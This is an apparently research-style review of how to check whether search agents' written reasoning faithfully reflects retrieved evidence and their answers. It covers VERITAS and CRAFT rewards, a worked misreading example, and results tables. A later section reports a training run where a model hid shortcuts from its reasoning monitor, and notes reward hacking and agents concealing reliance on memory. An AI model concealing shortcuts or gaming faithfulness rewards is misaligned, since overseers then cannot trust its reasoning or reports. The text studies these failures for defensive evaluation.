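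Even when a probe can read an answer from a model's hidden state, the model may not have decided on that answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined a model just before it named a wrong option in its reasoning. Their probe identified that option 96.6% of the time but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance, because the hidden state mostly reflected the next words. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the option about to be named. Li and colleagues' signal could also reflect upcoming words rather than a decision. It tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where the model has settled on a wrong one. Their replacement test is stronger evidence because it directly measures the effect on the answer.

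A consistent trace therefore doesn't show causal faithfulness. If a model recalls the price of £60 from a similar problem and then writes a correct calculation, VeriCoT can verify the steps and RACE can find agreement across samples, but neither can detect that the calculation had no effect on the answer.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect this by comparing the trace with the model's internal calculations. Their method traces which internal features influenced selected words in each sentence. It then builds one graph of the reasoning from these influences and another from the sentences as written. The further apart the graphs are, the more likely the trace is to be unfaithful. The method outperformed the other detectors tested on FaithCoT-Bench. But that benchmark's labels partly reflect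 visible faults such as logical inconsistencies, so the result doesn't show how well the method detects a trace that has no such faults but didn't influence the answer.

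## Checking systems that search and reason in turns

An ordinary RAG system fetches its documents once, before the model starts to answer. A search agent is a language model that writes a thought, sends a query to a search engine and reads the results, repeating these steps until it answers. It can misreport a document in one thought and contradict itself in the next, so a single run can contain both kinds of faithfulness hallucination. An early mistake can also change what the agent searches for later.

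### A run with one misread passage

Suppose a member of the shoe shop asks for the last day to return a pair delivered on 3 March. Customers have 14 days and members have seven days longer, so the right answer is 24 March. An agent produces this run:

1. Thought: I need the return period for members.
2. Query: member shoe returns period
3. Retrieved passages: "Customers may return unworn shoes within 14 days of delivery." "Members have seven days longer than other customers to return shoes."
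4. Thought: Members have seven days to return shoes. Seven days after 3 March is 10 March.
5. Answer: 10 March.

The second thought turns "seven days longer" into "seven days", and the answer follows from that thought.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the query follow from the first thought? | Passes |
| Does the second thought match the retrieved passages? | Fails |
| Does the answer follow from the second thought? | Passes |
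| Are the thoughts and the answer free of contradictions? | Passes |
| Do the retrieved passages support the answer? | Fails |

Checking only the agent's own writing reveals no error. Comparing the answer with the retrieved passages is enough to block the answer, but doesn't show where the error arose.

Suppose the second thought had been "The shop gives everyone three weeks, so the deadline is 24 March." The answer would be right and the passages would support it, so only comparing the thought with the passages would reveal the error.

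A thought often contains several steps, and it helps to know which one is wrong. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, built REVEAL, a benchmark for programs that verify reasoning chains. Its labels separately record whether a step is relevant to the question, whether the evidence supports it (attribution), and whether it follows logically. In the run above, "Members have seven days to return shoes" is relevant but fails on attribution. The date calculation that follows is relevant and logically correct. Labeling the whole thought "wrong" would hide the fact that the agent misread a passage but calculated correctly.

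### Three links to measure

*Beyond Correctness*, by researchers at Amazon Web Services and elsewhere, divides a run into three links and measures each one:

- **Thought to query.** The query should follow from a gap in the agent's knowledge that the thought just before it raised. An entailment classifier and a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, each check this.
- **Information to thought.** The thought after a search should be a valid summary, synthesis or deduction from what the search returned. The judge fails a thought that ignores the passages, contradicts them or adds unsupported claims.
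- **Thought to answer.** The last thought should entail the answer. One measure is an entailment classifier, and the other is string match, which tests whether the answer's text appears in the last thought.

The researchers applied these measures to three families of open agents trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter versions on HotpotQA. The first column of scores gives the share of answers that exactly match the reference answer, and the next two give the judge's scores.

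| Agent | Correct answers | Thought to query | Information to thought | Thought to answer, string match | Thought to answer, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 | 0.461 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 0.436 | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 | 0.022 |
| ReSearch | 0.406 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 | 0.813 |
| DeSA | 0.424 | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 | 0.378 |

Accuracy varies by only three percentage points among the agents, while their scores for using retrieved information range from 0.160 to 0.586. Although the researchers conclude that all the agents search for what their thoughts call for, only Search-R1 and ReSearch do so. DeSA scores 0.256 on the link between thoughts and searches.

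Search-R1's score of 0.564 means that about 44% of its thoughts after a search failed the judge's check. This isn't a rate of contradiction, because a thought that ignores the passages also fails. The version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting often moved straight to the next query without discussing the passages, and it tended to search until it ran out of turns and had to answer. Both behaviors lower the scores, even if the agent never misstates a document. A team that wants to count conflict errors needs a judge that separates ignored passages from misreported ones.

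### How the measure changes the rate

On NQ, a set of general questions that usually need only one fact, Search-R1's thought-to-answer score is 0.808 by string match and 0.583 by entailment. The two measures agree on 75.6% of answers, so about 23% of answers passed only the string match and about 1% passed only the entailment check.

After reading examples, the researchers blamed the classifier. It is meant to compare two full statements, but a short answer such as "10 March" isn't one, so the classifier often finds no entailment even when the thought gives that date. Combining the question and answer into one sentence before the check ("The last day to return the shoes is 10 March") might fix this.

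String match has the opposite weakness. It would pass the answer "10 March" if the last thought were "The deadline is 24 March, not 10 March", because the thought contains that date. It also fails a correct answer if the thought words it differently.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between agents. On NQ, Search-R1 scores far higher than the small agent DeSA-3B by string match (0.808 versus 0.452) but lower by entailment (0.583 versus 0.726). A thought-to-answer rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

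High agreement between two measures can also be misleading. On NQ, the judge and the classifier agreed on 94.7% of Search-R1's queries, which is partly why the researchers chose the cheaper classifier for this link. But Fleiss' kappa was only 0.058, barely above chance. Nearly every query passed both checks, so the agreement is weak evidence that the two checks would catch the same bad queries.

### Adding the links to the training reward

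VERITAS, the training method in *Beyond Correctness*, gives an agent credit for faithful links as well as for correct answers:

reward = 1.0 × correct answer + 0.05 × information to thought + 0.02 × thought to answer

The researchers left out the thought-to-query link because Search-R1 already did well on it. If each part ranges from 0 to 1, a correct and fully faithful run scores 1.07, and a correct run that fails both links scores 1.00. The run about the shoes scores 0.02, only because the answer appears in its last thought. Correctness counts for far more than faithfulness, and raising either faithfulness weight above 0.05 made the agent perform worse.

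Calling a large judge for every training run would be slow and expensive, so the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and used 24,000 of them to train a smaller reward model to imitate it. On 100 examples that one researcher labelled by hand, the reward model matched the researcher's labels on 91% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched them on 85%.

The timing of the reward also matters. VERITAS rewards only correct answers during the first pass through the training data, then phases in the faithfulness rewards over the next half pass. The table gives averages over seven question sets.

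| Training reward | Correct answers | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only (Search-R1) | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Plus information to thought | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| Plus both links | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

The researchers report relative gains in faithfulness of about 14% (8.5 percentage points) and 7.7% (6.2 points) with both links. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points. The second faithfulness reward added almost nothing to the first, which suggests that an agent that reports its evidence properly tends to answer in line with its thoughts anyway.

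The training helped least on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the agent was weakest and the questions require several facts. Information-to-thought faithfulness rose only from 0.349 to 0.356 there, compared with a rise from 0.762 to 0.929 on NQ.

Part of the improvement may come from exploiting errors in the reward model. The same reward model apparently scored the information-to-thought link in both training and these tests, so a habit that it wrongly scored highly would raise both the training reward and the test score. Gains on measures that the training didn't directly reward are stronger evidence. When the researchers rewarded only the information-to-thought link, the thought-to-answer score still rose from 0.808 to 0.869, and accuracy also rose.

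A further experiment added the information-to-thought reward from the first training step. The faithfulness score rose from 0.697 in the gradual version to 0.766, but accuracy fell from 0.447 to 0.433. The researchers call this reward hacking, earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. The figures also fit a milder explanation, that the agent became more faithful but explored fewer ways of finding answers. Human labels on a sample of both agents' thoughts could help decide between these explanations.

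### Does training for faithfulness cost accuracy?

VERITAS trains the whole search process, so its accuracy gain could come from better queries as well as better reading. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, published in February, kept the retrieved documents fixed and trained only the writing that follows. Their method, CRAFT, makes the model write four parts in order: a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning, and the answer. A model judge then asks four questions:

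1. Does the reasoning follow the plan?
2. Does it cite only documents from the list?
3. Does the answer follow from the reasoning?
4. Do the cited documents support the claims?

The reward for faithfulness is the share of these checks that the trace passes. Software computes separate rewards for the correct format, list of documents and answer. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of questions that require several documents. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, followed by the share of traces that the judge accepted as faithful overall.

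| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8%, 58.5% | 56.5%, 83.3% | 57.9%, 76.9% |
| All rewards except the judge's | 51.5%, 82.0% | 62.5%, 94.8% | 76.5%, 94.7% |
| All rewards | 53.1%, 83.9% | 64.1%, 96.3% | 78.2%, 96.8% |

Faithfulness and accuracy rose together, so the training did not reduce accuracy at this size. However, most of the gain in faithfulness came before the judge's reward was added. On MuSiQue, the other rewards account for 23.5 of the 25.4 points. Across all versions tested, the judge's reward added between 1.5 and 2.3 points of faithfulness and between 1.6 and 2.0 points of accuracy.

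In a version without the plan and the document list, rewarding only the format and the correct answer raised faithfulness by about five points on two sets and lowered it by 0.8 on the third. This suggests that answer-only rewards may not be the only cause of Search-R1's weak links. Search-R1 also has to work with whatever its own queries return, whereas CRAFT supplies the documents.

Models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters improved on all three sets, but the smallest, with 0.5 billion, got almost every question wrong. By the end of training, that model scored 0.88 out of 1 on the judge's individual checks, yet only about 1% of its test traces passed the overall verdict. The training and test questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that a trace can satisfy most of the individual checks and still be useless. Teams using such a reward should read samples of the traces rather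 than rely on the training score.

Liu and colleagues used the same judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for training and for most of the evaluation, so they asked two people to check it on 500 MuSiQue traces. The judge agreed with the human labels 91.6% of the time on whether the documents supported the claims. It flagged 83 of the 108 traces in which the people found unsupported claims, a recall of 77%, and wrongly failed 17 of the other 392. The trained model's true faithfulness may therefore differ somewhat from the published figures, but an error of this size could not explain a 25-point gain unless training had also made the judge's mistakes more common.

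### When training on the reasoning hides a behaviour

A Google result gives reason for caution about any reward that depends on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes it from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the model's written reasoning had affected its reward. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to that reasoning.

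Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the wording stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change.

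If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to about 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but someone monitoring its reasoning would have seen slightly fewer of them even though the total had risen.

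Unlike this penalty, the rewards for faithful traces in VERITAS and CRAFT are based on comparing the reasoning with retrieved documents, which the model can't change. If the agent learns to write "seven days longer" instead of "seven days", the trace is more accurate, whatever the reason. The Google result therefore doesn't show that training with these rewards fails to reduce misreported passages.

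Penalizing unsupported claims could make a trace less informative about how the agent reached its answer. Suppose an agent knows an answer from memory and writes, "The passages don't give the year, but I remember that it was 1912." A judge that penalizes unsupported claims could fail this thought. The agent might then get a higher reward by leaving out the admission and citing a loosely related passage. The trace would look better supported, but a reader could no longer tell that the answer came from memory.

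Neither VERITAS nor CRAFT tested for this. Liu and colleagues state that their measure covers whether the written trace is consistent and supported, not the computation behind it. A developer could check by changing answers in the retrieved passages, as with an ordinary RAG system, and comparing how often the agent follows the changes before and after training. If the faithfulness score rises but the agent follows no more of the changes, the training has probably improved the writing more than the use of evidence. Rewards should also not penalize an agent for honestly stating that the evidence is missing.

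The size of the effect in other systems is unknown. Google's figures come from one small run, and a penalty for mentioning shortcuts isn't the same as a reward for accurate citation. Models may also differ in how easily they can change their reasoning to suit a grader. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their chains of thought.

### Longer research runs

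The rates above for search agents all come from questions with short answers. They can't serve as error rates for research agents that run dozens of searches and write a report, but they suggest where checks on such agents would need to change.

The more readings a run contains, the more likely it is that at least one fails, just as an answer with more claims is more likely to trigger a false alarm. At Search-R1's pass rate of 0.564 on HotpotQA, only about 18% of runs with three independent readings would pass all three. Even at a pass rate of 0.95, only about 36% of runs with 20 readings would pass them all. A report on a long run should therefore give the position of the first failed link as well as the average score.

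The checks on the three links also compare only neighbouring parts of a run. If a thought after the eighth search misquotes a passage from the second, the information-to-thought judge cannot compare the quote with the passage, because it receives only the eighth set of results. It may also reject a correct thought that relies on the earlier passage. For long runs, the judge needs every passage retrieved so far, or a way to search them. Similarly, comparing the answer with only the last thought would miss a conflict with an earlier conclusion that the agent never withdrew.

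A misreading can also affect later steps without causing another link to fail. After wrongly deciding that members have seven days, the shop's agent might search for express return services. That query follows from the thought, so it would pass, as would an accurate summary of the results. Once a checker finds a misread passage, it should treat everything that depends on the misreading as suspect, even if the later links pass.

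String matching is not very useful for checking a long report, because no single phrase is the answer. The claim-by-claim checks for ordinary RAG answers still apply if the system saves every query and passage. They would test whether the report matches its sources. The information-to-thought check would help find the search where the agent went wrong.
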